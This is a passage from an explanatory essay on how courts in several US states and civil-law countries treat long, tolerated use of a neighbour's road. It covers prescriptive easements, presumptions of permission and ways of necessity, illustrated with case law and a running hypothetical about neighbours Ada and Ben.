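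The Idaho Supreme Court's *Spirit Lake Cabins, LLC v. Inland Empire Paper Company* (2026) was a hard test of this presumption, because the only land access to the claimant's property was a road across the paper company's timberland. In 1999 Gerald Neeser bought three lots on the south shore of Spirit Lake, in northern Idaho. Over the years he, his family, his guests and various tradesmen used that road, the M-1 Road.

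According to Justia's *Idaho Supreme Court Opinion Summaries*, the company's tract covered about 20,000 acres and had no improvements except logging roads. Other property owners and the general public also drove through it. In 2016 the company installed a gate and began requiring permits. Neeser's side refused to get one, and in 2018 he sued as trustee of his family trust.

The claimant at first won without a trial, but the Idaho Supreme Court set that judgment aside. After a trial in April 2024, the district judge found that the use of the road had been open and continuous, but presumed it was permissive because the land was wild. The use became adverse only in 2016, when the company restricted access and the claimant would not sign an agreement. The Supreme Court affirmed in May 2026, so the lots have no prescriptive easement. It agreed that the claimant had not rebutted the presumption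 with clear and convincing evidence. It also found that before 2016 the company neither knew nor had reason to know of any adverse use.

An Alabama court might have seen the case differently, because the exception in *Belcher* is for people who have no other vehicle access. The Idaho judges paid more attention to what the company could have noticed. When all sorts of people drive through a forest, an owner who sees one more truck has no reason to think its driver is claiming a right.

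The presumption of permission can also still apply after the land is no longer wild. In the Idaho Supreme Court case *Cook v. Van Orden*, Roger and Shelley Cook claimed a right to use a road that, according to Justia's summary, Shelley's family had used since homesteading their property in 1908. The courts presumed permission because the land was wild when the use began, and the owners won. In such cases, a century of use may help a claimant less than it seems to, because the earliest use is the most likely to have been permitted.

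The presumption would not help Ada, because she has a working field. It would help her only if the lane ran through open forest, or perhaps if it did when people first drove there.

### A road that was already there

Oregon courts ordinarily presume that open use for ten years was adverse. In *Wels v. Hippe* (2016, modified in 2017), the Oregon Supreme Court explained that this presumption makes sense when the claimant is a stranger to the owner, but not when the claimant drives on a road that the owner built or one whose origin nobody knows. For such roads, the court thought it more reasonable to assume "a friendly arrangement between neighbors".

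John Wels bought land near the Rogue River in 1998. He reached it along Lewis Creek Road, a dirt road that dated from at least 1932 and passed within 60 to 80 feet of the Hippes' house. The Hippes had put a chain across the road but left it unlocked and gave keys to the neighbours, including Wels. He sometimes levelled the road by dragging an iron bar behind his truck. Once he asked the Hippes whether he could trim the brush beside it, and they agreed.

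The disagreement began in 2008, when Wels wanted to build a cabin. The county would not issue permits until he had written confirmation that he could use the road. Some other owners along the road gave him easements, but the Hippes did not, and he sued.

Because the road was there before Wels and everybody shared it, he needed clear and convincing evidence of either interference with the owners' use of it or a known claim of right. The trial judge had found interference based on the dust and noise that reached the Hippes' house. The Supreme Court disagreed because dust and noise can bother people at home without making the road harder for them to use. There was also no evidence that the Hippes knew, or should have known, of his claim.

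The court contrasted him with the claimants in *Davis v. Gassner* (1975), whose neighbour had strung a wire across a road they all used. They cut the wire, kept driving and complained to the neighbour about it, so the neighbour could hardly have thought they were relying on his goodwill.

This approach is easy to understand from the owner's side. If Ada already drives on the lane, she can't tell what Ben thinks his rights are from seeing him drive there too. But it disadvantages considerate people. A man who pulls over to let Ada pass and never argues with her provides no evidence of adversity, however long he does so, while a claimant who blocks her way or cuts her wire has the best chance of succeeding.

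Alaska has a similar presumption for private drives. In *Dault v. Shaw* (2013), the state's Supreme Court reversed a trial judge's finding of a prescriptive easement over part of a trail in a subdivision. The original developers had built the drive for their own use, so the court presumed that anyone else on it had permission.

### A state that has not made up its mind

In some places even a lawyer may not be able to tell Cara who has the burden of proof. In Arkansas, a church and its pastor appealed after a trial judge found that their opponents had a prescriptive easement (*East Macedonia Baptist Church, Inc. v. Pettit*, Court of Appeals of Arkansas, 2024). One of the parties then asked the state's highest court to review the case. The court declined, but a justice wrote that it should have agreed because "our case law on prescriptive easements is unclear" (*East Macedonia Baptist Church,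 Inc. v. Pettit*, Supreme Court of Arkansas, 2025).

That was a separate opinion, not a ruling of the court, so it did not change Arkansas law. But it is unusual for a judge to say this about a doctrine that Arkansas courts have applied for generations, and it is a reason to be cautious about any confident summary of the state's rule. *Williams v. Fears* does not settle the question, because everybody in that case knew that Jesse Fears had allowed his neighbour to make the road.

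### The lane under each rule

The table applies these rules to the original dispute between Ada and Ben. It assumes that the lane was there before Ben came, that Ada uses it too, and that neither has evidence about permission.

| Where | What the court presumes | Who probably wins | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state that presumes adverse use and makes no exception for shared roads | Ben had no permission | Ben | Ada proves that she gave permission |
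| Most states, according to Lovett | Ben had no permission, unless a special circumstance applies | Ada, if the state has an exception that fits the lane; otherwise Ben | Evidence about the lane's origin, or about how the neighbours got on |
| Oregon | Ben had permission, because the road was already there | Ada | Ben obstructed her use of the lane, or she knew that he claimed a right |
| Idaho, under the wild-land rule alone | Nothing in Ada's favour, because her field is not wild | Ben has the better chance | The lane ran through open forest when the use began |
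| Alabama | Ben had permission, because this is a road | Ada | Ben has no other way to reach his house by car |
| North Carolina | Ben had permission | Ada | Ben gravelled the lane, believing that he had a right to use it |
| West Virginia | Nothing, so Ben must prove that he had no permission | Ada | Ben has clear and convincing evidence of adversity |
| Arkansas | Unclear | Hard to predict | A ruling from the state's Supreme Court |

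The second row is the least certain, and it covers most of the country. A court with no special rule for shared roads may still have one for neighbours who get on well, and it would then want more evidence about the twenty years of waving.

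## When do friendly relations between neighbours count as permission?

American courts often treat a use as permitted if one neighbour allowed it out of courtesy, even if neither ever mentioned it. They call this neighbourly accommodation. It could defeat Ben's claim to an easement over the lane, because Ada waved at him for twenty years and never spoke about his use of it. She would not have to prove that any particular wave meant "go ahead", but she would have to give the court some reason to think courtesy explained her silence. Courts disagree about how much evidence they need. In Washington, it is probably enough that two neighbours used the same road for years without quarrelling.

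### The road between the alfalfa and the grapes

Mack and Mary Gamboa, the claimants in *Gamboa v. Clark*, moved to a 17-acre alfalfa farm at Sunnyside, in Yakima County, in 1992. John and Deborah Clark bought the 25 acres next door in 1995 and grew Concord grapes. The gravel road between the farms left the public highway on the Gamboas' land but soon crossed onto the Clarks' land, where most of it lay. The Gamboas drove on it to reach their house. The Clarks had a separate driveway to their own house but needed the road to tend their westernmost vines.

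The Gamboas occasionally scraped the road level and once spread gravel on it. The trial judge found that they had also cleared snow from it, although one of their own witnesses, a neighbour, testified that it rarely snows in Sunnyside. They could have built a driveway across their own field, but they would have had to move irrigation equipment and give up some of their alfalfa.

In 2008 the families fell out over the Gamboas' dogs and began exchanging letters. That October Mr Gamboa complained that the Clarks' irrigation water was staining his family's vehicles and making ruts in "my driveway". Mr Clark replied in December that he and his wife owned the road, and he suggested a survey. The families shared the cost of the survey, which showed that most of the road was on the Clarks' land.

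The Clarks' lawyer then offered the Gamboas a lease at a dollar a day. Paying it would have looked like an admission that the road belonged to the Clarks, much as paying fifteen shillings a year did in *Gardner*. The Gamboas' lawyer answered that they would not sign a lease for something they already had. In July 2009 Mr Clark told the Gamboas they were trespassing, and in September the Gamboas sued.

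### One set of facts in three courts

The Gamboas won at trial. They had used the road openly for about sixteen years before the quarrel, and the judge held that such use is adverse unless the owner can show that he permitted it. Mr Clark had not given express or implied permission, so the Gamboas had an easement.

In 2014 the Washington Court of Appeals reversed that decision by two votes to one. Judge Siddoway, for the majority, started from the opposite presumption, that a person who uses someone else's land does so with permission. Long and open use can replace this with a presumption of adverse use "unless otherwise explained", in the words of the 1942 decision *Northwest Cities*. Siddoway thought neighbourly accommodation was one such explanation. If the evidence reasonably suggested accommodation, the presumption of permission stayed in place and the Gamboas had to overcome it.

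She also had a practical reason. Washington courts give no weight to an owner's private belief that a neighbour is using the land with permission. If they also presumed that the use was adverse, an owner who had kept quiet would have almost no way to rebut that presumption.

Chief Judge Korsmo dissented. He agreed that a trial judge may infer permission from neighbourly conduct, but thought the judge didn't have to. The trial judge, who had heard the witnesses, had declined to draw that inference, and Korsmo thought the appeal court should leave the decision alone.

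Korsmo also suspected that each family had assumed it owned the road and had let the other use it. If so, it is awkward to call the arrangement a favour by the Clarks, since the Gamboas would have thought they were the ones doing the favour. In *Hinman*, the North Carolina court made a similar point about Bennie Church's silence.

The Washington Supreme Court affirmed the result in 2015, but on narrower grounds. Justice Owens held that the presumption of permission applies in only three situations. The first is unenclosed land. The second is a road that the owner made or maintained and that the neighbour used without getting in the way. The third is enclosed or developed land where it is reasonable to infer that the owner allowed the use through "neighborly sufferance or acquiescence". She decided the case on the third ground.

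The Court of Appeals had also relied on the rule about owner-built roads. Owens rejected this because nothing showed that the Clarks, or the family who sold to them, had created or maintained the road. Her statement about maintenance is hard to reconcile with the trial judge's finding that the Clarks maintained the road for farming. But she had the better argument about who built it. Both farms came from a single 42-acre property that its owners divided in 1964, and the Gamboas bought their part from those owners. If the original owners built the road, the Gamboas could trace their title to its builders just as the Clarks could.

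### A "fairly low bar"

Owens called the evidence an owner needs for an inference of neighbourly courtesy "a fairly low bar". Her example, from an old treatise, was people who travel a neighbour's private road along with the neighbour and others, "nothing further appearing". It was enough for her that the Gamboas and the Clarks were neighbours who used the road for their own purposes and knew about each other's use, and that neither family objected until 2008.

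The Court of Appeals said the two families had been friendly for years, but Owens did not rely on any particular kindness between them. Under her reasoning, two households that shared a road for ten years and barely spoke might also be accommodating each other, as long as they didn't argue.

It is not clear how far this goes. In *Drake v. Smersh* (2004), another division of the Washington Court of Appeals had upheld an easement over a driveway that lay largely on a neighbour's land. Successive owners of the house had used and maintained the driveway for decades, with the neighbours' knowledge and without objection. Korsmo thought the case very similar to the Gamboas'. Siddoway distinguished it because the court in *Drake* had found no evidence of a neighbourly relationship. If she was right, a Washington claimant may still do better by showing that he and the owner were strangers.

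Once the presumption applied, the Gamboas could defeat it by showing either that they had interfered in some manner with the Clarks' use of the land or that the Clarks had done something to acknowledge the Gamboas' right. Showing that nobody had given permission was not enough. Blading the road did not interfere with the Clarks' use, because they also wanted a road there and a smoother one suited them. The Court of Appeals had added that the Gamboas' maintenance only helped them use the road in the particular way the Clarks were allowing.

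The result was different in *Northwest Cities*, where a power company had laid out a road across industrial land in Yakima and regularly improved it. The owner lived forty miles away, and there was no evidence that she knew the company had entered her land. The company had altered the land, which is clearly different from joining in the use of a neighbour's road.

The Gamboas sincerely believed that the road was theirs, but the court followed *Dunbar* and called this irrelevant. That removed the best reason for doubting that they were enjoying a favour, since people who think they own a road aren't relying on anybody's goodwill when they drive on it. The court's answer is that the Clarks could see only their neighbours driving home, not what those neighbours believed.

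Mr Gamboa wrote "my driveway" too late to help his claim. If he had sent the same letter in 1996, he would have told the Clarks plainly that he claimed the road. The letter does not fit neatly into either of Owens's two ways of defeating the presumption, because it would not have interfered with the Clarks' farming and they would have admitted nothing by receiving it. But it looks like the "distinct and positive assertion" that can make even an expressly permitted use adverse. If a letter could overcome Ada's "of course", it should also overcome her silence, so a court would probably have accepted it.

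### A cup of sugar on Vashon Island

The court took its idea of neighbourly courtesy from a dispute about a beach path. In *Roediger v. Cullen*, Justice Robinson (1946) described a community on the southern shore of Vashon Island that began when squatters put up shacks on a disused military reservation in the early 1900s. They made parts of the path by walking to one another's houses. Later the residents bought their lots from the federal government, and the path became the easiest way to the ferry and a small store. The walk to the ferry dock took Mr Roediger about twelve minutes by the path and thirty-five by the county road, which opened in 1931 or 1932.

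All the residents maintained the path. When winter storms washed parts of it away, they would choose a Sunday to repair them, whether the damage was on their own lots or someone else's. They built and rebuilt a stretch of walkway the same way.

The dispute began on a cramped lot near the ferry, where the path passed within six or eight feet of Mr Huhn's front windows. In 1943 he moved the path behind a house on the lot, with a flight of steps. In May 1944 he and other owners posted a notice closing the way to the public, and he later built a house across the original route. Residents further along the beach sued for a prescriptive right. Their witnesses all swore that they had never asked for or received permission, and the residents argued that their use must therefore have been adverse.

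Robinson disagreed, because a court can infer permission from circumstances. He imagined a Mrs A who crosses the lots of B and C to borrow a cup of sugar from Mrs D, and asked whether she begins to acquire a right against B and C because they don't stop her. In the case itself, children had crossed the lots to get to school, and at high tide some residents would have been "imprisoned on their own lots" without such crossings. He concluded that the path had grown out of "mutual neighborly acquiescence", so its use had been permissive from the start. Nobody had told the owners that the use was not permissive before they put up the notice.

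The inference is strong on these facts because the residents crossed their neighbours' lots and let their neighbours cross theirs. A resident who blocked the path across his lot could expect a neighbour to block him at the next one. People in that position plausibly understood that they were putting up with one another.

The Gamboas' case looks more one-sided. They were the only people who used the road as a driveway, and most of it lay on the Clarks' land. There may have been a little give and take, since the Clarks would have crossed the Gamboas' land on the first stretch whenever they came in from the highway, but Owens did not rely on this. She applied *Roediger*'s sentence about neighbours travelling a private road together to a case where only one side benefited much from the other's tolerance.

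Owens did treat the beach path in *Roediger* differently in one respect. Because the court there had found the use permissive from its beginning, the residents could succeed only by proving that they had openly claimed a right. She called this a stronger presumption than is typical when neighbours accommodate each other. She didn't explain precisely when it applies, though the word "mutual" may be the clue. The Gamboas failed even under the weaker presumption.

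### Evidence of friendship in New York

New York's courts presume that long, open and continuous use was hostile, or adverse. The owner can rebut this presumption by proving that she gave express permission, or that she and the claimant had a relationship of neighbourly cooperation and accommodation. If she proves such a relationship, the claimant must point to facts showing that his use was still hostile.

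In a dispute at Jacobi Point on Lake George, one of the claimants himself supplied evidence for the owners of the neighbouring land. W. Park Allen and his co-claimants had a deeded right of way over that land. They said they had also used a track at the back to reach a part of their own land that they could not otherwise get to. The neighbours, who had bought in 1997, blocked the track with a house and a septic system and narrowed the deeded way with trees and a large boulder. The claimants sought prescriptive rights over the track and the full former width of the deeded way.

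In *Allen v Mastrianni*, Allen testified that all the families on the point had understood since 1892, when a Dr Jacobi arrived, that "everyone had free range". The layout of the land meant they had to cross one another's property. Justice Carpinello (2003) held that this history implied permission, so the presumption of hostility never arose. The claimants had no evidence that anyone had told the owners of a hostile claim, so they lost on these claims without a trial.

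Allen's account resembles the evidence about Vashon Island. Families had crossed each other's land for generations because they had to, and someone who had grown up with the arrangement could describe the understanding behind it. An owner who only says she was being neighbourly has much weaker evidence.

In the New York Appellate Division's *Reed v. Piedimonte* (1988), a warehouse owner's employees and tenants had used a driveway since 1943. James Piedimonte bought the land under it in 1970 and permanently blocked it in 1985. He argued that the previous owner had allowed the traffic as a neighbourly accommodation. The court replied that "a mere claim of neighborly accommodation is not proof of permission". It also noted that the previous owner had once put up a temporary barrier, which suggested that he had not been happy to let people through. The warehouse owner won because he had acquired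 an easement well before Piedimonte bought the land.

On Lord Bingham's reasoning about occasional closures, a barrier can be evidence of permission only if it keeps people out. The barricades in *Reed* never effectively interrupted the traffic to the warehouse, so they showed the owner's reluctance without establishing his control.

In *Bekkering v. Christiana*, Justice Clark (2024) applied the New York rules to a fifteen-foot alley in the village of Scotia. Don Bekkering had run a funeral home beside it since January 1973 and lined up cars in the alley for processions. Jeffrey Christiana, whose company owns the alley, had bought a property beside it in 1980 and leased the premises there to a Dunkin' Donuts. In 2015 the shop's operator got approval for a drive-through whose customers would leave by the alley. Bekkering and another neighbour sued the next year.

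The trial judge found that the neighbours had used the alley by permission, mainly because Bekkering and the doughnut shop's operators had cooperated with each other. But the operators had only taken over in 1996, when Bekkering had already been using the alley for more than twenty years, and New York requires only ten. Cooperation that began then could not take away an easement he might already have had, so the appeal court looked at the years from 1973 to 1995.

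For those years the owners had very little evidence. Christiana said he had quietly allowed his neighbours to use the alley, but he admitted he had never told any of them. He had left the upkeep of the property to his tenant and did not "really know" Bekkering. The court held that "silent acquiescence" does not establish permission, and on 31 October 2024 it declared that Bekkering and the other neighbour had a right of way.

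Christiana might have done better in Washington, since several neighbours and their customers had long used the alley together and nobody had objected. In New York he needed to prove a relationship, and he barely had one. Ada's position there falls between Christiana's and that of the families at Jacobi Point. She and Ben know each other, and she can prove twenty years of waving. Her case would be stronger if she could also show that they did each other favours, for instance that he ploughed snow from her yard or she fed his animals while he was away.

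In *Stephen W. Riffle v. S. David Smith* (2014), landowners asked the Maine Supreme Judicial Court for a "friendly-neighbor" exception to the state's presumption that long use is adverse. They were appealing, on this and other grounds, a trial court's decision to give one couple an easement over a small triangle of land, where the couple parked and which they crossed to reach the rest of their parking area. It would be unsafe to assume that Maine has either adopted or ruled out such an exception.

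This could matter a good deal in communities like Small Point, in Phippsburg, Maine, where property owners had used the Navy Road for decades before others put up a gate. The owners' law firm, Drummond Woodsum, announced in *Litigation Victories* that a court had found in *Hankin v. Sewall* that they held prescriptive easements.

### Two statements from Nebraska

In May 2025 the Nebraska Supreme Court said that "implied acquiescence is not the same as permission". It also said that a neighbourly accommodation or courtesy cannot become a prescriptive easement. These statements seem to conflict, since an owner who accommodates her neighbour usually does so by acquiescing.

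The case was about a trail in Otoe County, where Barbara Fey's family has owned farmland since 1857. The Little Nemaha River runs through the farm, and vehicles can reach about eighteen acres on the far side only by crossing the neighbouring land. Fey's relatives, tenants and guests had used a trail over that land for more than sixty years. They grew crops and grazed cattle on the eighteen acres, hunted and camped there, and held an annual family trapshoot. Jeffery Olson and Dianne Dowding bought the neighbouring land in 2016 and later locked the gate.

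Gail Wurtele, who will own the family's land after Fey, testified that nobody had asked for or given permission. When the owners' lawyer pressed her on whether the use had nevertheless been permissive, she said, "We used it when we needed it and nobody questioned it." The owners argued that this answer showed consent.

Justice Miller-Lerman (2025), in *Fey v. Olson*, saw at most acquiescence and upheld the family's easement. She reconciled the court's two statements by saying that accommodation "rests on evidence of neighborliness", and that there was none here. The statements are consistent if acquiescence means simply failing to object and accommodation means failing to object out of neighbourly courtesy. An owner who relies on accommodation therefore has to prove that courtesy.

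The distinction is workable, but the court applied it rather strictly. Fey herself had testified that for many years the earlier owners "crossed the property of one another". That sounds like neighbourliness, and similar testimony from Allen helped defeat his claim in New York. Miller-Lerman mentioned Fey's testimony when setting out the facts, but did not discuss it when rejecting the owners' argument.

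She could have distinguished the two cases. Allen had described an understanding among all the families on the point, whereas Fey had said only that people crossed. The trail was also the only way to get a combine harvester to the eighteen acres, and one might expect a family to insist on such a route if anyone had questioned it. But the residents of Vashon Island had also once had no other way out, and Robinson thought that made courtesy more likely.

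Who bore the burden of proof probably mattered more. Nebraska presumed that the family's use was adverse, so Olson and Dowding needed evidence about the decades before they arrived, and they had none. In Washington, shared and peaceful use of the trail might have raised a presumption in their favour. Both states treat courtesy as permission, but they differ on who loses when the only evidence is that nobody complained.

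### What counts as evidence of courtesy

The *Restatement* lists family ties, friendly relations and a local custom of letting neighbours cross to reach fields and public roads among the facts that can lead a court to presume permission. Family ties are the easiest to understand, because a man who walks through his brother's yard isn't usually claiming a right to do so. But a person can still acquire an easement over a relative's land, as Pedro did over his brother's strip in *Maestas*.

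Judges also look at whether both neighbours used the way. Washington courts accept any such sharing as evidence of courtesy, but it is stronger evidence when the owner got something in return. On Vashon Island and at Jacobi Point, each household crossed its neighbours' land and let them cross its own, which gives a court some reason to suppose that they were exchanging favours. If Ada and Ben both drive on Ada's lane, the sharing shows only that his driving did not bother her enough for her to complain.

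Repairs are harder to interpret. The Sunday working parties on Vashon Island were part of the evidence of cooperation, and the Gamboas' blading made no difference. The Court of Appeals in *Gamboa* cited *Woods v. Hart*, a 1969 Oregon case where the court thought a user who shares the work and expense of a road may simply be compensating the owner for the privilege of using it. Yet the farmer in *Maloney*, in New South Wales, strengthened his claim by paying to maintain the road. If Ben fills the potholes, he could be looking after what he thinks is his or thanking Ada for letting him through. It would help a court to know whether they had ever discussed the cost. A new road is much better evidence for the claimant, as *Northwest Cities* shows, at least if he built it without asking.

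The effect of a gate depends on who can open it. The Hippes' unlocked chain in Oregon suggests that they agreed to people coming through. The barrier in *Reed* suggested the opposite, because the owner had put it up to block the traffic. A locked gate that appears after the prescriptive period, like the one in *Fey*, is weak evidence of what the earlier owners thought and usually just prompts the lawsuit.

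Claimants often stress that they never asked for permission. The residents of Vashon Island, the Gamboas, Bekkering and the Fey family all relied on this. It helped Bekkering and the Fey family, who benefited from a presumption of adverse use, but not the claimants in Washington. Robinson's example of the cup of sugar suggests why not asking proves so little by itself. Neighbours on good terms often don't ask, because asking would suggest that the answer might be no.

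New neighbours can change the character of an arrangement without anyone saying so. When a lawyer asked Huhn whether he objected to people from further along the beach walking past his window, he said "Not my old friends, no," but he did object to people he didn't know. His answer is good evidence that he had been letting the old residents through as a courtesy, and that such a courtesy can be personal. The trial judge in *Drake* reasoned that an accommodation between the original owners of two properties had ended with them, and gave the later owner an easement.

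The timing of a friendship can decide a case. Suppose Ben and Ada were strangers for their first ten years as neighbours and became good friends in the eleventh. In New York, Ben could have his easement before the friendship began, and *Bekkering* suggests that he would keep it. If they had instead been close from the start and stopped speaking after ten years, a court could infer that Ben's use began with permission, and the end of the friendship would not by itself start the ten-year period.

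## How do civil-law countries treat tolerated use?

In France, a civil-law country whose private law rests on a code with Roman roots, Ada would not have to argue about what her wave meant. This is because acts of "mere tolerance" cannot be the basis for possession or prescription under article 2262, as translated in Petroff Law Firm's *Article 2262 of the French Civil Code*. The rule appeared in the original 1804 code as article 2232, which Criminocorpus' *Le Code civil* (2023) reproduces in the same words.

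To claim a right by prescription in France, a person must first have possessed it, which means acting as its holder for the required time. Someone who uses the land only because the owner tolerates it doesn't possess the right, so the time never starts to run. English judges would call Ada's silence acquiescence and count it in Ben's favour. Beaussonie (2014), in *Chronique de droit des biens*, sums up two rulings of that year by France's highest civil court as "tolérer, ce n'est pas offrir" (to tolerate is not to offer).

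### Why a French lane needs a deed

A second French rule would defeat Ben's claim even if Ada had never tolerated his use. The code divides servitudes into continuous ones, which work by themselves, and discontinuous ones, which someone has to exercise each time. The original article 688, in Criminocorpus' *Code civil* (2023), lists water pipes, drains and views as continuous, and rights of way, drawing water and grazing as discontinuous. Mallet-Bricout (2004) explains that the category determines how a person can acquire the servitude.

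Under article 691, a discontinuous servitude can arise only by title, such as a deed. According to Petroff Law Firm's *Article 691 of the French Civil Code*, even immemorial possession is not enough. The one exception is for rights that people acquired by possession before the code, in regions where the old law allowed it.

So Ben could drive over the lane for sixty years, telling Ada every year that it was his, and still not gain a right of way. The article on tolerance matters more for continuous, visible servitudes, because thirty years' possession can create them. If Ben had built a window too close to the boundary, overlooking Ada's field, she might have to show that she had merely tolerated it.

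There is some reason for the code to be stricter about lanes than about windows. A window is there all day, whereas a person crossing a field leaves it unchanged. Occasional crossings are often allowed as a favour, and are easily mistaken for one when they are not.

### Italy, Louisiana and Austria

Italian law has a similar rule on tolerance but lets people gain rights of way by long use. Under article 1144 of the Italian Civil Code, a person cannot acquire possession through acts that another person tolerates. But twenty years' possession can create a right of way if visible works serve it, such as a surfaced track. Italian courts therefore have to decide whether an owner was tolerating the traffic.

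Courts in civil-law countries look at how long the use lasted and how much it affected the owner. Brief or slight use suggests tolerance, as do ties of family or friendship. Long and substantial use suggests that the user was exercising a right, since few people continue a burdensome favour for decades. Judges more readily treat long use between relatives as tolerated, because they expect relatives to be generous for longer than friends or neighbours.

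On this approach, Ben would have a fair chance in Italy. He has driven past every day for twenty years, he isn't related to Ada, and they are barely friends. In Washington, those quiet years of sharing the lane would count as evidence that she had permitted it, but an Italian judge could take such long use as a sign that she had not merely tolerated it.

Louisiana's civil code descends from French and Spanish law, while the rest of the United States mostly follows the English tradition. The state once had the French rule on rights of way, but since 1978 it has allowed "apparent" servitudes, those with visible signs such as a roadway, to arise from thirty years' possession. Ten years are enough for someone who acts in good faith under a document that looks like a valid grant. Ben has no document, so he would need another ten years of driving, and he would still lose if he had been driving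 with Ada's permission.

Austrian law lets users acquire servitudes by thirty years' use, although servitudes must generally be registered. The Austrian Supreme Court (OGH 2000) also found a right of way after a much shorter time. The owners of two neighbouring plots had each used a track that crossed both properties, and for more than sixteen years neither had objected. The court saw no reasonable ground to doubt that each had meant to grant the other a right of way.

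In *Roediger*, the Washington court inferred only permission from a similar exchange. Both inferences are reasonable, because neighbours who let each other through every day may be swapping favours, or may be sharing a road that each believes is permanent.

### Three garages

German law leaves Ben less room than Italian or Austrian law. Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, BGH) explained why in *Ordnungsmäßige Benutzung eines Gewerbegrundstücks* (V ZR 155/18, 24 January 2020). The case concerned three adjoining houses that faced a public street. Their owners had garages at the back, which they reached by crossing somebody else's land. Earlier owners of that land had tolerated the traffic for decades, and the present owner had also tolerated it at first.

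In 2016 the present owner wrote to the neighbours to end "the loan agreement" over a contractual right of way granted more than thirty years earlier, and announced that the way would close on 1 January 2017. The owner began building a gate in December. The neighbours sued and won in two courts.

The Higher Regional Court in Cologne had relied on customary law. A 1940 site plan showed the access, and in a 1969 letter a previous owner assumed there was a right of way, though one "not secured" as a property right. The court thought everyone involved had believed the way was a matter of legal right and duty. In its view, long practice together with that belief could create a customary right even between a few neighbours.

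The BGH disagreed. A custom can be a source of law in Germany only if it works like a statute, as a general rule that many people treat as binding in many legal relationships. The rule can be confined to one district, and the BGH had recognised in a case from East Frisia that customary rights of way could arise locally. But a practice among the owners of a few particular plots is not a general rule, however long they keep it up and whatever they believe about it.

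If the judges had accepted the Cologne court's theory, the neighbours would have gained an easement that did not appear in the land register. The drafters of the German Civil Code, which took effect in 1900, had deliberately ruled that out. They feared that someone might sneak into a right by "continued abuse of a courtesy". They also worried about expensive lawsuits between people who claimed unregistered easements and buyers who had never heard of them.

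The drafters knowingly gave up the Prussian rule that let people acquire easements by thirty years' uninterrupted use. Rights acquired under the old laws can still exist today. The BGH also mentioned Austria, where a person can gain a right to drive along a forest track after thirty years if the ruts make the traffic obvious to the owner.

The court also rejected the neighbours' other arguments for upholding the judgment. Any agreement would have given them at most a gratuitous loan, which an owner can end at any time. They also could not rely on the general duties of consideration between neighbours in German law, because the code has a specific provision for people who need access and courts may not use those duties to extend it.

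The BGH sent the case back so that the Cologne court could apply that provision. It also told the court to consider whether an earlier buyer had promised, in the contract of sale, to respect a right of way for the neighbours. The neighbours had lost their customary right but might still have won the case.

### Buying a way out

If a plot lacks the connection to a public road needed for its proper use, section 917 of the German code lets its owner require the neighbours to tolerate a way across their land, called a *Notweg* or way of necessity. OLG Hamm's *Notwegerecht* (2019), a press release from a regional appeal court, describes an investment company that bought a residential plot at a forced sale. The court held that a home must be reachable by car, so the company did not have to accept access by helicopter.

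German courts apply the test strictly. In the 2020 case, the three houses already had a public street in front of them, and the BGH said that, as homes, they would not qualify, even if residents had to carry their dustbins through the house or buy smaller bins to fit a narrow hallway.

The garages didn't support the claim either. They had no building permission and could not get it now, because planning law requires a registered easement or a similar public undertaking for the access, and a way of necessity doesn't count. A business with bulky goods to unload might need a rear entrance, but the BGH doubted that these plots were large enough.

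In January 2025, the court repeated the point about homes, holding that an owner whose house plot meets a public road doesn't need to park on the plot (BGH, 2025). But in March it accepted that the way of necessity to a home with no road frontage normally includes driving in to park (BGH, 2025).

The neighbour who has to accept the way receives an annual payment, which can be small. In OLG Nürnberg's *Anspruch auf Notweg* (2022), the court thought €30 a year could be enough for a strip of about 48 square metres. It lay at the edge of the plot, and a third person already had a right of way over it.

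The yearly payment in *Gardner* was a sign of permission. The German payment instead indicates that no permission is needed, because it pays for access that the neighbour cannot legally refuse.

French law has a similar remedy. Under article 682, an owner whose land has no adequate way out to the public road can claim a passage over the neighbours' land, but must pay compensation in proportion to the damage he causes. Article 694 of the Swiss Civil Code requires "full compensation". If there are several neighbours, according to droit-bilingue.ch's *Art. 694*, the claim lies first against the one whom it is most reasonable to ask, given who used to own the land and where the paths ran, and then against the one whom the passage would harm least.

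In France, long use does have some effect once land is landlocked, though it does not create the right to cross a neighbour's land. In a case about a parcel whose owners claimed a way over a company's path, the Cour de cassation (2004) stated that thirty years' continuous use settles the route of such a passage and how it is used. If the owner of the land being crossed never asks for compensation, she can also lose the right to it by lapse of time, while the passage continues.

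### Ada and Ben in France and Germany

If Ben's house also fronts a public road, Ada can close the lane in either country. His twenty years of driving on it would not prevent this, and neither would a longer period of use. In Germany, a judge would treat any understanding between them as at most a loan that she could end.

If the lane is his only way out, he can claim passage in both countries, and could have done so from the first day. In France a judge could still move his route to another part of the field, because he needs another ten years of use to fix it. In Germany the passage would normally let him drive home and park, and Ada could ask for a yearly payment, probably more than €30 if the lane runs the length of her field and nobody else has a right over it.

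He would be less secure than if he had an easement. If the council later built a road to his house, the necessity would end and Ada could stop him using her lane. An English right of way acquired by prescription would survive the new road.

### Access without prescription

Under German law, decades of toleration between neighbours have no legal effect, but a landlocked owner can still get access to his house. A country can therefore keep people from being cut off from the road without turning an owner's silence into a permanent right. It can grant access to those who need it and make them pay for it. Someone who moved in last week would then have as good a claim as a family that had used the lane since 1908.

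It doesn't follow that England or Washington could drop prescription and get the same results. English law also has a "way of necessity", but it arises only where an owner divides his land and leaves part of it without access. If Ben's house and Ada's field never belonged to the same person, Ben can't demand a way in exchange for payment. Long use may be his only route to a right, so prescription in England gives some landlocked owners the access they would get under section 917 in Germany. A country doesn't need a civil code to have such a remedy, however. Van der Merwe notes that South African judges developed their own way of necessity case by case, from the same Roman starting point as the German one.

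The land register matters too. German drafters could tell neighbours to register any right they wanted to last, because registration would be the usual way to create an easement. In England, a buyer can still find that the land is subject to an unregistered easement.

The German rule also harms some long-term users. The people with the garages had used the way for decades, and a previous owner had acknowledged in a letter that they had some kind of right. Rödl's *Immobilien-Streiflicht* (2020), a law firm's newsletter on the case, advises checking whether access to a plot is legally secured, because a plot without secure access can lose much of its value. That is sound advice for a buyer with a lawyer, but it is less useful to someone who was already using the way before the present owner arrived.

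## Should the law presume that neighbours are being generous?

German judges can ignore decades of toleration because a landlocked owner can pay for access across a neighbour's land. American common law never developed a general remedy of that kind, so when two neighbours have shared a lane for years without discussing it, American judges have to choose which of them to protect. Some protect the lane's owner because they assume she allowed the use out of kindness.

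### The owner who was only being kind

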